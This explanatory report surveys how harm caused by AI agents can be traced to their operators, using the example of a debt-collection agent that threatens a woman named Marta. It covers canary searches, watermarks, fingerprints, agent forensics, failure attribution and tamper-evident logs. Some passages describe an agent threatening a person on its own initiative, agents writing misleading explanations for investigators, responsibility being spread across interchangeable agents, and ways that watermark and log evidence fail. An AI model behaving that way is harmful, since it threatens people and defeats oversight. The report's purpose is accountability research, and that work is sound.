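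Exact-text canaries did better where the operator made no attempt to remove them. The search recovered every reference code the researchers put into a conversation and every random identifier the hacking agent passed to its model. Whether a code reached the model varied. Chocron and colleagues tested this for web pages by running marked pages through common text-extraction tools. The best-placed visible codes nearly always survived simple extraction, and each of them survived more than 60% of the time when a language model did the extracting.

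These results come from a laboratory, and the tests may overstate how well the method works. The same model wrote the synthetic conversations and inserted the habits, so the detector may have learned how that model displays a habit and might do worse with replies that a police officer types by hand. Commercial agents run on much larger models, and Chocron and colleagues did not test any provider's live service.

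In the web and cyber settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones. A detector has more chances to find something in a longer text, so some of the measured recall may be due to length alone. The researchers did not compare texts of equal length. In the cyber setting, they also discarded any rewritten page on which the detector found none of the planted properties, which removed some of the hardest cases.

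The cyber numbers are also imprecise. The search found 27 of 28 marked sessions, a recall of 96.4%, but with so few sessions the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 82% to 99%. With 150 unmarked sessions, each false match raises the false-match rate by 0.7 percentage points. Chocron and colleagues acknowledge that they set the cyber detector's sensitivity after seeing how the alternatives performed.

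An informed operator can sharply reduce the search's recall in short conversations. The search also cannot find an operator who runs a model on its own machines.

### How often a match is right

Even with a false-match rate of 0.20%, whether a match is reliable enough to act on depends on how many sessions the provider searches. Suppose 10,000 unrelated sessions were active in the four minutes around 10.42, along with the one that was threatening Marta. At the stricter conversation setting, the search would wrongly match about 20 of the unrelated sessions and would find the true one 79% of the time. The share of correct matches would therefore be about 0.79 ÷ (0.79 + 20), or 4%.

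More generally, if r is recall, f is the false-match rate and N is the number of unrelated sessions, the share of matches that are correct is r ÷ (r + N × f). With only 100 unrelated sessions in the window, a match would be right about 80% of the time. If the abuse team did not know which provider hosted the model and had to ask five, each with 10,000 sessions, the figure would fall below 1%.

Chocron and colleagues describe the result as a list of candidates for the provider's abuse team to review, and they want thresholds to reflect how serious a mistake would be. They do not propose suspending every matching account, which would punish some twenty innocent customers to stop one debt-collection agent. The ranking should help reviewers, since a session with all nine habits is better evidence than one with six. Reviewers could also look for the threats themselves in each candidate session,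 if the provider has kept the model's replies.

The authority can also repeat the test. Suppose the abuse team sends another set of replies in the same conversation, with a fresh draw of nine habits, and accepts only a session that matches both times. If the two results are independent, an unrelated session has a 0.20% × 0.20% chance of matching twice, so we would expect 0.04 false matches among 10,000 sessions. Recall would fall from 79% to 79% × 79%, or about 62%. A double match would then be right about 94% of the time, or 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.04).

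The two results may well be correlated. A customer who writes like a lawyer, with exact figures, Latin phrases and answers to objections nobody has raised, is likely to match more than one draw of habits. Two draws of nine from a list of 30 also share 2.7 habits on average, so whatever triggered the detector the first time may trigger it again. If one in ten of the sessions that matched falsely the first time did so again, two false matches would remain, and a double match would be right only about a quarter of the time.

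After a day's wait, the agent may be running in a new session, so the provider would have to compare accounts, and large accounts have more chances to produce a false match. A reseller with 500 sessions open during each search would have a 63% chance of at least one false match in each search and a 40% chance of false matches in both, even if every result were independent.

An exact-text canary largely avoids this problem, because a long random code is very unlikely to appear in another user's session. The debt-collection firm is not trying to hide, so the abuse team would do best to search for the invented case number first, and search by habits only if no provider finds it.

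### What the logs still contain

Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep text they can search, but this has become less certain for large business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) lets eligible customers have the company keep neither their prompts nor the model's responses once it has processed a request. The company is testing automated checks for misuse across several interactions while the text stays in storage the customer controls or under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI would learn the type and severity of a suspected problem but would not see the text.

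By default, Anthropic does not keep the content of conversations with most of its models when customers reach them through its programming interface, according to its *API and data retention*. For its most capable models, however, it has required prompts and outputs to be kept for 30 days since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The company's reason, which supports the case for logs, is that sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks across several sessions and accounts, so checking each exchange separately and then discarding it will miss the pattern.

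Many customers, especially in regulated industries, found the requirement hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise in which eligible organisations can store the records in their own cloud accounts. Anthropic's automated systems would still examine recent traffic for serious misuse, but the alerts would go to the customer. The new arrangement is due to reach customers in stages from autumn 2026.

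This could leave the suspect holding the evidence needed for tracing. If the debt-collection firm had such an arrangement, its staff would control the log that showed what its agent had done to Marta. A canary search might still be possible, because automated systems could look for the case number and report only whether they found it. But somebody would have to build a way to send the result to an outside authority, and the two companies' announcements describe alerts about misuse, not searches on a victim's behalf.

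Where providers keep the text, 30 days is a short limit. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reported in late September on agent activity dating back to at least early March. A 30-day log would have lost the March records months earlier. A planted canary suits a short limit better than most evidence does, because the authority knows within minutes what to ask for. A quick request might also preserve the session, since Anthropic keeps some data for longer to enforce its usage policy or comply with the law (Anthropic, *How long do you store my organization’s data?*).

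The search also requires an honest provider. A provider could conceal a match to protect a valuable customer, and the authority would have no independent way to check. Thieves may also have access to what a provider receives. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* reports that the security firm Dragos put a different fake secret into each of about two million prompts. Dragos says attackers later used some of those secrets at three AI providers. Some of the prompts carried an instruction not to retain data. The report is a reason to be careful about which companies receive an authority's canaries, though it does not show that any provider would falsify a search.

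Even an accurate match may identify another victim rather than the attacker. Anthropic has seen misuse by someone who had stolen a business customer's login credentials. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, describes an agent that takes over AI models their owners have left exposed and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Tracing those attacks to the model would lead to its owner. That still helps, because the owner can shut off the access and may have records of where the intruder came from.

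### Whether ordinary investigation is enough

Police already trace anonymous harassers through phone records, payments and court orders, and the same methods would probably work in Marta's case. The debt-collection firm had no reason to hide, and it presumably bought its phone number in its own name.

Chocron and colleagues argue that such investigations do not scale. Each case takes about as long to investigate whether the harasser is a person or a program, but an operator can add another hundred agents without hiring anyone. In one of their examples, a single romance-scam agent talks to hundreds of victims at once.

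Catching the person behind a romance scam ends all of that person's conversations at once, so the number of agents may overstate the problem. But police first have to realise that the complaints are connected, and the victims may have dealt with different names, photographs and phone numbers. A provider that searched for canaries from ten of those conversations could see that all ten led to the same account, and investigators could then open one case instead of ten.

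How much time this saves depends on the number of false matches. Suppose an authority deals with 1,000 conversations a month, each with one true session among 10,000 unrelated ones. With a single search per conversation at the stricter setting, providers would find about 790 of the true sessions and report around 20,000 false ones, more than most abuse teams could review. If the authority required two matches, and the matches were independent, providers would find about 620 true sessions and report around 40 false ones. The authority would still need legal process, or the provider's help, to learn who owned each account.

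## Identifying a model or a faulty agent from the traces left behind

A model provider may have deleted its logs, or may refuse to search them. Investigators then have to start with whatever they can get, which in Marta's case is fourteen text messages. The wording may help show whether an AI wrote them and, if so, which model. If the police identify the debt-collection firm by other means, they can seize the machine its agent ran on, which may reveal the account the agent used and what an employee told it to do. If the firm ran several agents as a team, its records may also help show which one made the mistake.

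### Text watermarks

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the software around the model picks one. To watermark the text, the software uses a secret key to bias those picks. In one widely studied design, the software uses the key and the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" list and a "red" list before each pick, then makes green tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice because several words would usually be reasonable, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens.

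If γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, a text of T tokens written without the key should contain about γT green ones. If the detector counts G green tokens, it calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds chance. With a threshold of z = 4, about three unmarked texts in 100,000 would pass as marked, provided that each token behaves like an independent coin toss.

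A watermark is much easier to detect in longer text. Suppose each message to Marta has 25 tokens, half the vocabulary is green, and the watermark raises the share of green tokens to 75%. One message gives a z-score of only 2.5, but all fourteen together give 9.4.

Ordinary editing weakens the signal. If an employee rewords the drafts and changes one token in five, each changed token loses its mark, and so does the token after it, whose list depended on the old one. About 64% of the tokens still carry the bias, and the green share falls to 66%. The fourteen messages together would still pass comfortably, with a score of 6.0, but a single message would drop to 1.6. These figures assume ideal conditions, which real messages don't meet. A reference number or a stock legal phrase leaves the model no choice of words, so it carries no mark. A phrase repeated in every message gets the same lists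 each time, so a detector that counts each repetition as new evidence will produce more false matches than the formula predicts.

A provider would normally use the same key for all its customers, so a match points to the provider's model and not to an account. The absence of a match is weak evidence that no model was involved, because the software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, and a company that hosts an open-weight model may not have added one. A match also doesn't prove that an agent sent the messages. A person could have asked a chatbot to word a threat and then sent it by hand, and anyone who had learned the key could watermark their own text.

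### Model fingerprints

A model fingerprint is a pattern in a model's weights or answers that distinguishes it from other models. Some developers plant one. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the developer has the model memorise an artificial and abnormal piece of data, which might be a nonsense question with a fixed answer. If somebody else's service later gives that answer, it probably runs on the same model or a copy. If an unrelated model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving each planted answer, and the questions were independent, its chance of giving three out of three would be one in a billion.

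Investigators can also look for patterns that nobody planted. They put the same questions to many known models, record the answers, and train a classifier to tell the models apart. The classifier can only choose among models it was trained on, so it will match an unfamiliar model to the most similar known one unless its designers include a "none of these" option. Anyone who holds the weights of two models can compare them directly. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) mentions "model-DNA" methods of this type, which support claims that one model derives from another.

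Fourteen short threats contain little text for a classifier to analyze. The firm's instructions shape the style of the messages, and further training or heavy editing can blur any remaining pattern. An abuse team could slip test questions into its replies to the agent, but the agent would answer as a debt collector, and its software might send different messages to different models. Staeves and colleagues think that deciding whether one model is a stolen copy of another still requires new techniques, even when investigators can examine any planted markings.

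Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the model, and every business that rents it would match.

### What a seized machine contains

Investigators can learn much more from a seized computer. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) examined OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own machines and instruct through apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. A language model chooses the actions, and OpenClaw carries them out by sending emails, controlling a browser or running commands. Gruber and Hilgert installed OpenClaw on a virtual computer, gave it a series of tasks and copied the disk after each one. By comparing successive copies, they identified the files each task had created or changed.

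They found most of the agent's data in a single hidden folder. If the debt-collection firm had used OpenClaw, a configuration file would list the model, the messaging channels and the agent's permissions, and dated backups would show roughly what the settings were on the weekend of the threats. Another file would hold the credentials the agent used to log in to its model provider. The police could ask the hosting company whose account those credentials belonged to, which they could not learn by analyzing the wording of the messages.

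The agent's memory consists mostly of ordinary text files, including daily notes, a profile of the user and a list of facts that the agent loads when it starts work. A note might record that Marta worked at a particular school.

Session transcripts are the richest source of evidence. They contain the messages sent and received, the agent's tool calls and, if the model provider returned any, reasoning traces. Each tool call has an identifier that matches it to its result, so investigators could follow the agent from a web search for Marta's name, to the page that mentioned her school, to the command that sent Sunday's threat. When an instruction arrives through Telegram, the transcript can also include the sender's name, handle and account number, so the police might learn which employee wrote "be persistent".

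The transcript would also help establish what that employee knew. With some models, OpenClaw shows the user only the final reply, not the reasoning or the tool calls. The employee might have read "I have followed up with the debtor" and never seen the threats.

All these files are on the suspect's own machine, where the suspect can alter them, but some alterations leave traces. When a user deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript and removes it from an index, but the contents stay on the disk. OpenClaw also keeps separate activity logs, and a tool call that appears in these logs but not in the transcript suggests that somebody has edited the transcript. Investigators would have to compare the two quickly, because OpenClaw deletes logs older than 24 hours when its logging system starts.

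Gruber and Hilgert studied one version of OpenClaw on one operating system. They did not examine the computer's working memory or its network traffic, or test how long the evidence lasts. OpenClaw was changing quickly while they worked, so some of the file locations they reported may already be out of date.

### From direct instruction to the agent's own initiative

Gruber and Hilgert connect an action to a person by tracing it back through the transcript and placing it on a scale, from directly instructed by the user, to derived by the agent from an ambiguous instruction, to initiated by the agent. If the evidence isn't enough to place it, they classify the action as indeterminate.

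If the employee had written "tell her someone will wait outside the school", the threat would be directly instructed. The employee wrote "Be persistent", so the threat is an interpretation of a vague instruction. If nobody had asked for further contact after Saturday and the agent had decided by itself to look up the school and write again, Sunday's message would belong at the autonomous end of the scale.

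Investigators can easily misread the record when they apply this scale. They may miss a person's role in a scheduled message, which has no human request immediately before it even if an employee set up the schedule a month earlier. They may also mistake an agent's instructions for a person's. OpenClaw's main agent can hand work to temporary subagents, and its instructions are labeled "user" in the subagents' transcripts. An investigator who saw only such a transcript might conclude that a person had ordered the threat.

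A full set of files can still support more than one explanation. OpenClaw does not save the exact text given to the model at each step, and the memory files that supplied part of that text may have changed since. The reasoning traces are incomplete too. Gruber and Hilgert note that the providers of leading models such as Claude and Gemini return summaries of the reasoning rather than the full text. They also cite research in which models often failed to mention the cues that had shaped their answers.

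Rerunning the agent does not establish whether the transcript is accurate, because the agent may behave differently the next time. When Gruber and Hilgert asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of recurring tasks. They could not make it behave identically across runs even when they fixed every setting under their control. A rerun of Marta's weekend that produced fourteen polite reminders would not show that the transcript was false.

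Many reruns would be more informative than one. If the agent made threats in 30 of 100 runs with the words "be persistent" and in 2 of 100 without them, the firm would have trouble arguing that the phrase made no difference. But because the agent sometimes made threats without the phrase, nobody could be sure that the phrase caused the threats on the real weekend.

### What each investigator can reach

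Few investigators can examine the whole system, and their conclusions depend on which parts they can examine. In their August 2026 process model, Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, investigators have the model's weights, training data and development records. Grey-box access covers the system around the model, including its prompts, logs, stored documents and tool calls. Investigators with black-box access see only inputs and outputs.

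They illustrate these levels with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's AI assistant, which over several weeks begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. Three parties investigate the cause, which could be tampered training data, a false document in the assistant's store, a hidden instruction in something it read, a model update or a weakness in the checks on its tools.

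| Access | Investigator | Finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Model provider | Links the behaviour to tampered examples in the model's later training | High |
| Grey-box | Advice firm | The suspect document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, and the policy checks ran as configured | Medium |
| Black-box | Regulator | The behaviour was systematically harmful, but its cause is unclear | Low |

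Dehghantanha and Homayoun assigned these confidence levels to show how the model works, and they have not yet tested the procedure on a set of real investigations. They warn that the methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently, so "high" is relative. The provider has the best evidence but may also be to blame.

Investigators need to start with the evidence that disappears fastest. Some evidence, such as the numbers in the processor's memory and the complete text given to the model, lasts only while the model is answering, unless somebody logs the text. Logs and stored documents last longer. Weights and training data last longest and are often the best evidence of why a model misbehaved, but they usually stay with the developer, so victims and regulators tend to have little access to them.

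In the example, the regulator also discovers that the provider has updated the model since the incident, so it may end up testing the wrong version. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record that links an observed behaviour to the exact model version, settings and stored documents behind it. Without this record, an outsider usually has to assume that the model being tested is the one that caused the harm.

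Marta has only black-box access, but the model is open-weight, so an expert working for her could examine its weights without the hosting company's help. The expert would still lack the training data and the firm's instructions, and would need to know which version the company was running that weekend.

### Questions that still lack a forensic technique

In *FALC*, published in November 2026, Staeves and colleagues listed the traces that an AI system leaves at each stage of its life, from planning and data collection to everyday use. They matched the traces to questions that might arise in a criminal case, and judged whether investigators could answer each question with established techniques, with adapted ones, or only with techniques that don't yet exist.

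Examiners can use established techniques to find out what actions an AI system performed, how a user interacted with it, and whether someone swapped the model during deployment. They need new techniques to link the system's actions to a user's input. In Marta's case, an examiner can show that the employee wrote "be persistent" and that the agent later sent a threat, but has no established method for showing that the employee's words led to the threat. Staeves and colleagues consider this link essential because without it nobody can attribute an AI system's malicious action to a person.

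Gruber and Hilgert are more optimistic, and write that investigators can often reconstruct the chain from a request, through the model's reasoning, to a tool call. The two accounts are easier to reconcile in simple cases. If a user asks an agent to delete a file and it does, the transcript probably explains why. The transcript is much less conclusive when a vague instruction, an old memory and a web page could each have prompted the same action.

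Other questions on the list concern the model itself. Investigators have no established way to determine what a model was built to do, whether it has memorised particular content, or how a change to its training data affected its behaviour. Staeves and colleagues judge that detecting deepfakes also needs new techniques, even though investigators may have watermarks and other markings to work with. Deepfake detection bears on the first of the five questions, whether an AI was involved at all.

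Staeves and colleagues advise investigators to begin with ordinary documents and often to examine the model last. The debt-collection firm's policies, test results and version histories can be read without special techniques, and might show that a manager had known about the threats for a month. They acknowledge that sorting questions into categories involves judgement. They checked their list of traces against only one real investigation, into a crash involving an Uber test car that was driving itself, so the list may be incomplete for other types of system.

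### Finding the faulty agent in a team

A transcript is harder to interpret when several agents have worked together. Suppose the debt-collection firm had used one agent to read invoices, another to find contact details and a third to write the messages. Investigators would already know the firm's identity by this stage, but they would still need to find which agent's mistake led to the harm. Researchers call this failure attribution, and they have studied it mainly in teams of agents that gave wrong answers to research questions, rather than teams that hurt anyone.

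*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) gives a simple example in which a team of agents had to find the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. One step correctly produced Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy. The error passed into the final answer, so several steps contain the wrong town, although only one introduced it.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created Who&When, the first benchmark for the problem. It has 184 failed runs from 127 teams of agents. For each run, human experts marked the decisive error, which is the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, with the later steps adjusted to follow from the correction.

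The three experts found this difficult. They spent about 84 hours on the task, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the cases before they discussed them.

Zhang and colleagues then had a language model, GPT-4o, look for the errors. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole record at once, and found the exact step 14.2% of the time when it read one step at a time. These were the best results for each task among the three methods tested.

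Later methods give the model more help. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) traces information backwards from the failed result, shortlists up to four suspect steps, and asks the model whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. The model's judgment is not tested by rerunning the agents. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) follows the handoffs between agents and removes repeated and irrelevant text from the record before the model sees it.

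The table gives the share of failures for which each method named the right agent and the exact step. In some tests the model also received the correct answer to the team's task, which makes the error easier to spot.

| Study | Failed runs | Correct answer given | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Who&When | Average of with and without | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 58 from a hand-built team | No | 74.1% | 32.8% |
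| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, 126 from automatically built teams | No | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Luo and colleagues | Who&When, all 184 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Luo and colleagues | LongRCA, 1,140 long runs | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Accuracy on Who&When has improved a great deal since 2025, but the best methods still miss the exact step more than half the time. Long records are harder. Runs in LongRCA average 156 steps, and the method of Luo and colleagues came within five steps of the error in only 36% of them. Using a different model may not help much, since Luo and colleagues found the exact step on Who&When in 46.2% of cases with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 46.7% with GLM-5.3-Flash.

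A recent result from Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) looks far better. In *RecordRoute*, they trained a small program on labelled failures, and it found the exact step where the error occurred in 90.9% of 6,257 runs from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept those that then failed. The error's location is therefore certain, which is never quite true when experts have to judge it.

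The same method did much worse on failures that had arisen naturally. It found the exact step in 27.1% of the cases in one collection and 37.5% in another. In the second collection, the correct step was among its top three suggestions 78% of the time, which would at least give a human investigator a useful shortlist. Duan and colleagues also tested the program on inserted errors in types of agent system absent from its training. It was right 49.0% of the time, compared with 49.4% for always blaming the last step. The program may have partly learned what inserted errors look like in familiar systems, which would be of little use in a real investigation.

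### When no single agent is to blame

Even a perfect method's answer would depend on the definition of the responsible step. Zhang and colleagues define it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which failure was inevitable.

Different agents can be at fault under these definitions. Suppose the contact agent copied Marta's number by mistake, and the writing agent was supposed to check it against the client's file but sent the message without looking. Correcting the first mistake would have protected Marta, so the contact agent would be at fault under the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues. But harm became inevitable only when the writing agent skipped the check, which could still have caught the mistake. A firm repairing its system would want to know about both errors.

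In the story as first told, neither agent made that mistake, because the wrong digit was already in the firm's file. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that the agent is not always at fault, and advises investigators to rule out faults in its surroundings first, such as a broken component, a wrong permission or a badly specified task. They can do this by changing one part at a time and checking whether the failure depends on it. If the agents behaved properly after someone corrected the number, the file would be at fault. The wrong number wouldn't explain the threats, though, because with the correct number they would have gone to the real debtor instead. Investigators would have to test the employee's instruction and the model separately, and if the evidence fitted both explanations, they should call the cause "unresolved".

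## The case for records kept in advance and opened only after harm

An incident can be traced afterward only if somebody has already kept a record. A model provider's customer accounts already form a register, though a private one. Registers also depend on logs, because an entry that names the firm does not show that the firm's agent wrote to Marta.

The two approaches can therefore be partly combined. A third position is that companies should create records in advance, keep them closed, and open them only when someone can show harm. The florist's details would stay unread in a provider's files unless someone showed harm. People who accept this still have to settle which records to require, who should hold them and who may open them.

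### Checking the customer

The hosting company's customer file is only as reliable as the proof of identity the company required. If the firm signed up with a throwaway email address and a prepaid card, even a perfect canary match leads only to that address. Chan and colleagues note that some online services can link an action only to a pseudonymous user.

A model provider could instead run know-your-customer checks, as banks do. It would ask each customer for a company number and the name of a responsible person, check them against the official company register and the payment account, and store the result with the customer's account. If a search or a court order later identified a session, the provider would already have a verified name.

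*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) mentions proposals of similar checks for companies that rent out computing power. A cloud company that rents out bare machines would learn less than a model provider, because it doesn't normally see the text going through a model that the customer has installed. But if an agent on one of its machines broke into somebody's server, the company could still say who was renting that machine at the time.

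These checks can trace an incident only as far as an account. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for software. When agents share a key, the check identifies only the firm, which then has to work out which agent caused the incident. The checks also do little about resellers and stolen credentials.

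### Identity escrow

In identity escrow, a trusted party holds the real name behind an identifier and releases it only on stated grounds. Chan and colleagues compare this to internet service providers, which can share user information in response to a criminal investigation. They say it is still unclear how anyone could do this for AI agents, but the signed credentials used by registers suggest how it might work.

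The debt-collection firm would prove its identity to an escrow holder. The holder would store the name and issue a random identifier, with a signed statement that it had verified the owner. The agent would sign its requests, as a registered agent does. A website could confirm that a verified party was responsible for the agent, but would see only the identifier. After an incident, the injured party would send the holder the signed request and explain what had happened. The holder would check the signature and decide whether the grounds were good enough to act.

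Chan and colleagues suggest that the intermediary could act on the information without giving out the name. It might pass Marta's complaint to the firm or withdraw the agent's credential, and either could be enough if she only wants the messages to stop. But her texts carried no identifier, so escrow would help her only if the messaging service had demanded one before giving the agent a number, and had kept it.

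The holder also has to decide whether an agent uses the same identifier everywhere. If it does, any two services can compare records and learn about the firm's business. If the agent uses a new identifier each time, complaints from fourteen victims look unrelated to everyone except the holder. A zero-knowledge proof can hide even more, by letting an agent show that it has a valid credential without revealing the credential. Otsuka and colleagues found no framework that reconciles tracing with privacy, because investigators need to link events across agents and time, while privacy requires that the same events stay unlinked. Letting only the escrow holder link them seems a reasonable compromise, though it makes the holder a very attractive target for thieves.

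### Recording who delegated what

South and colleagues propose a signed delegation to record what the firm had authorised its agent to do, which a name alone does not show. Their design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that let people sign in to one website with an account from another.

The employee first signs in to an OpenID provider, a service that vouches for people's identities, and registers the agent there. Three tokens, or small signed files, then describe the arrangement:

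- The user's ID token identifies the employee.
- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can list its capabilities and limits.
- The delegation token refers to both of the others and sets out what the agent may do and until when. The employee signs it. It can also give the address of a log.

At present, an agent often acts as if it were the user. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends access tokens that name both the user and the agent, so that a service's records separate what the user did from what the agent did on the user's behalf. A service that receives these tokens checks the signatures, confirms that the delegation is still valid, and compares the requested action with the permissions.

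South and colleagues consider plain-language permissions too ambiguous to enforce on their own, and rely mainly on structured limits on files, accounts, web addresses and other resources. The firm's token might have let the agent text only numbers in the case file, and only on weekdays. Marta's weekend messages would have been visibly unauthorised. The wrong number would still have been permitted, because it was in the case file, and a list of permitted numbers doesn't show whether a message is a threat. The instruction to "be persistent" would also be lost unless somebody had logged it.

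Authorisation is harder to trace through longer chains of agents. Suppose the firm's agent asks another company's agent to find addresses, and that agent passes part of the job to a third. Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed protocol that could prove, three or four steps down, which person had authorised which agent to do what. Designers want each agent to pass on narrower permissions than it received, a rule called scope attenuation. But services have no common vocabulary for permissions, so software cannot reliably tell whether one set is narrower than another.

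### Logs that reveal tampering

A log is poor evidence if its keeper can quietly rewrite it. A hash chain makes rewriting detectable. The software computes a hash, a short digest that changes if anything in the input changes, from each new entry together with the previous hash:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the new entry and H is the hash function. If the firm deletes Sunday's threat, the later hashes no longer match the remaining entries. The firm could recompute all of those hashes, so it also has to deposit the latest hash regularly with an outsider. A rewritten chain will not match the deposited hash, and the outsider learns nothing about the content.

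The hashes take up so little space that a company could keep them for years after deleting the text, as *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes. If another party had kept a copy, the hash could show that it was genuine. Without a copy, the hash would show only that an entry had existed.

A hash chain protects the entries in a record but does not show that the record is complete. Sardianos and colleagues therefore have the recorder number the entries on each channel, so that a later omission leaves a gap in the sequence. This numbering cannot reveal messages sent through a channel that nobody was recording.

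### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

European law already requires some of these records, but the duties do not apply yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, a high-risk AI system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after sale and during operation. Detailed minimum requirements exist only for some biometric systems. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

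Article 19 requires the system's supplier to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless another law requires otherwise (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The European Commission's *Article 26* puts a similar duty, also with a six-month minimum, on deployers, the Act's word for those who use a system under their own authority. Both duties cover only logs under the supplier's or deployer's control.

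Like the duty to register, the three articles apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the Digital Omnibus, appeared nine days before the first of these duties was originally due to apply. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard, on quality management, had come out.

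Most of the agents discussed here fall outside these duties. Chasing invoices is not a listed use, so neither the debt-collection firm nor its supplier would have to log anything under them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows two further exclusions. The Act does not apply to research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. It also places no deployer obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a stalker who runs an agent at home would have no duty to keep its logs.

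Even for a high-risk system, the phrase "under their control" may leave a gap. If the hosting company held the only full record of a session, the system's supplier and its user could each say the log was somebody else's. Another weakness, according to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, is that typical logs list inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors but don't record confusion between people and software over who was meant to check what, which causes many serious failures.

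Six months can also be too short. A company that kept its logs for exactly that long would have deleted the earliest traces of the rogue agent activity in Cable and colleagues' report a few weeks before the report came out.

### HANSARD and the problem of suspects who write the record

Forensic readiness means arranging before an incident for useful evidence to exist afterwards. In August 2026, Sardianos and colleagues published a design for it for teams of agents that may belong to several organisations. They object that in existing designs "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent that expects an investigation might write innocent-sounding explanations of its actions, and whoever runs the logging system might leave entries out.

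They are especially worried about "attribution laundering", which spreads a harmful act over interchangeable agents. Suppose the firm had three identical writing agents, each of which would pick up a job another had dropped. If an investigator asks whether Marta would have been threatened without agent A, the answer is yes, because B or C would have done it. The same is true for B and C, so no agent seems to have made a difference.

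HANSARD's answer is to keep the other agents' behavior fixed at what they actually did. On Sunday, B and C did nothing. If the investigators rerun the evening without A and with B and C still doing nothing, the threat disappears, so A counts as a cause. The investigators also report that they had to hold two agents' behavior fixed to establish this.

The other part measures how far the harm belongs to the group. Let v(S) be the fall in the probability of harm when the investigators remove a set of agents S and rerun the events. If 𝒜 is the whole team, the "synergy residual" is

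ρ = (v(𝒜) − Σ v({a})) / v(𝒜)

where the sum runs over the agents one at a time. Say that removing all three writing agents always prevents the threat, and removing any single one prevents it in 5% of reruns. Then ρ = (1 − 0.15) / 1 = 0.85. A value near 1 means that no single agent was decisive. In a production line of three agents where each step is essential, removing any one prevents the harm, and ρ = (1 − 3) / 1 = −2. Spreading the work over more spare agents pushes ρ up, so the attempt to hide responsibility leaves a mark. A high value is no proof of intent, though, because engineers also use spare agents to keep a service running when one fails.

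The reruns are of little use without a trustworthy record. HANSARD would therefore have recording programs outside the agents' control, called witnesses, make an entry whenever an agent calls a model, uses a tool, messages another agent, writes to memory or delegates a task. The witnesses number and chain their entries and continuously publish hashes. An agent's own account of its reasoning is also kept, but investigators must treat it as something to be explained, not as evidence of why the agent acted.

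Before the system starts work, the company running it also seals and publishes a "readiness profile", which lists the channels the witnesses cover and the known channels they don't, and states how long the records will last. If Sunday's messages can't be found later, an investigator can use the profile to tell whether the company never promised to record them or whether records that should exist are missing.

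The quality of the evidence then limits what investigators may conclude.

| Tier | Evidence | What investigators may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story from the available traces | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed log from one witness, with proof that it is unaltered and has no gaps | What the log recorded, and advice on repairs |
| E2 | E1, plus reruns that support a cause, with their margin of error | What caused the harm |
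| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in separately controlled systems | Which person or organisation to name |

A company that prepared nothing can never get beyond E0, however hard its investigators work later. Sardianos and colleagues expect most real investigations to stop at E1. They want the limits because a tidy log from one source can lead investigators to confidently accuse the wrong party.

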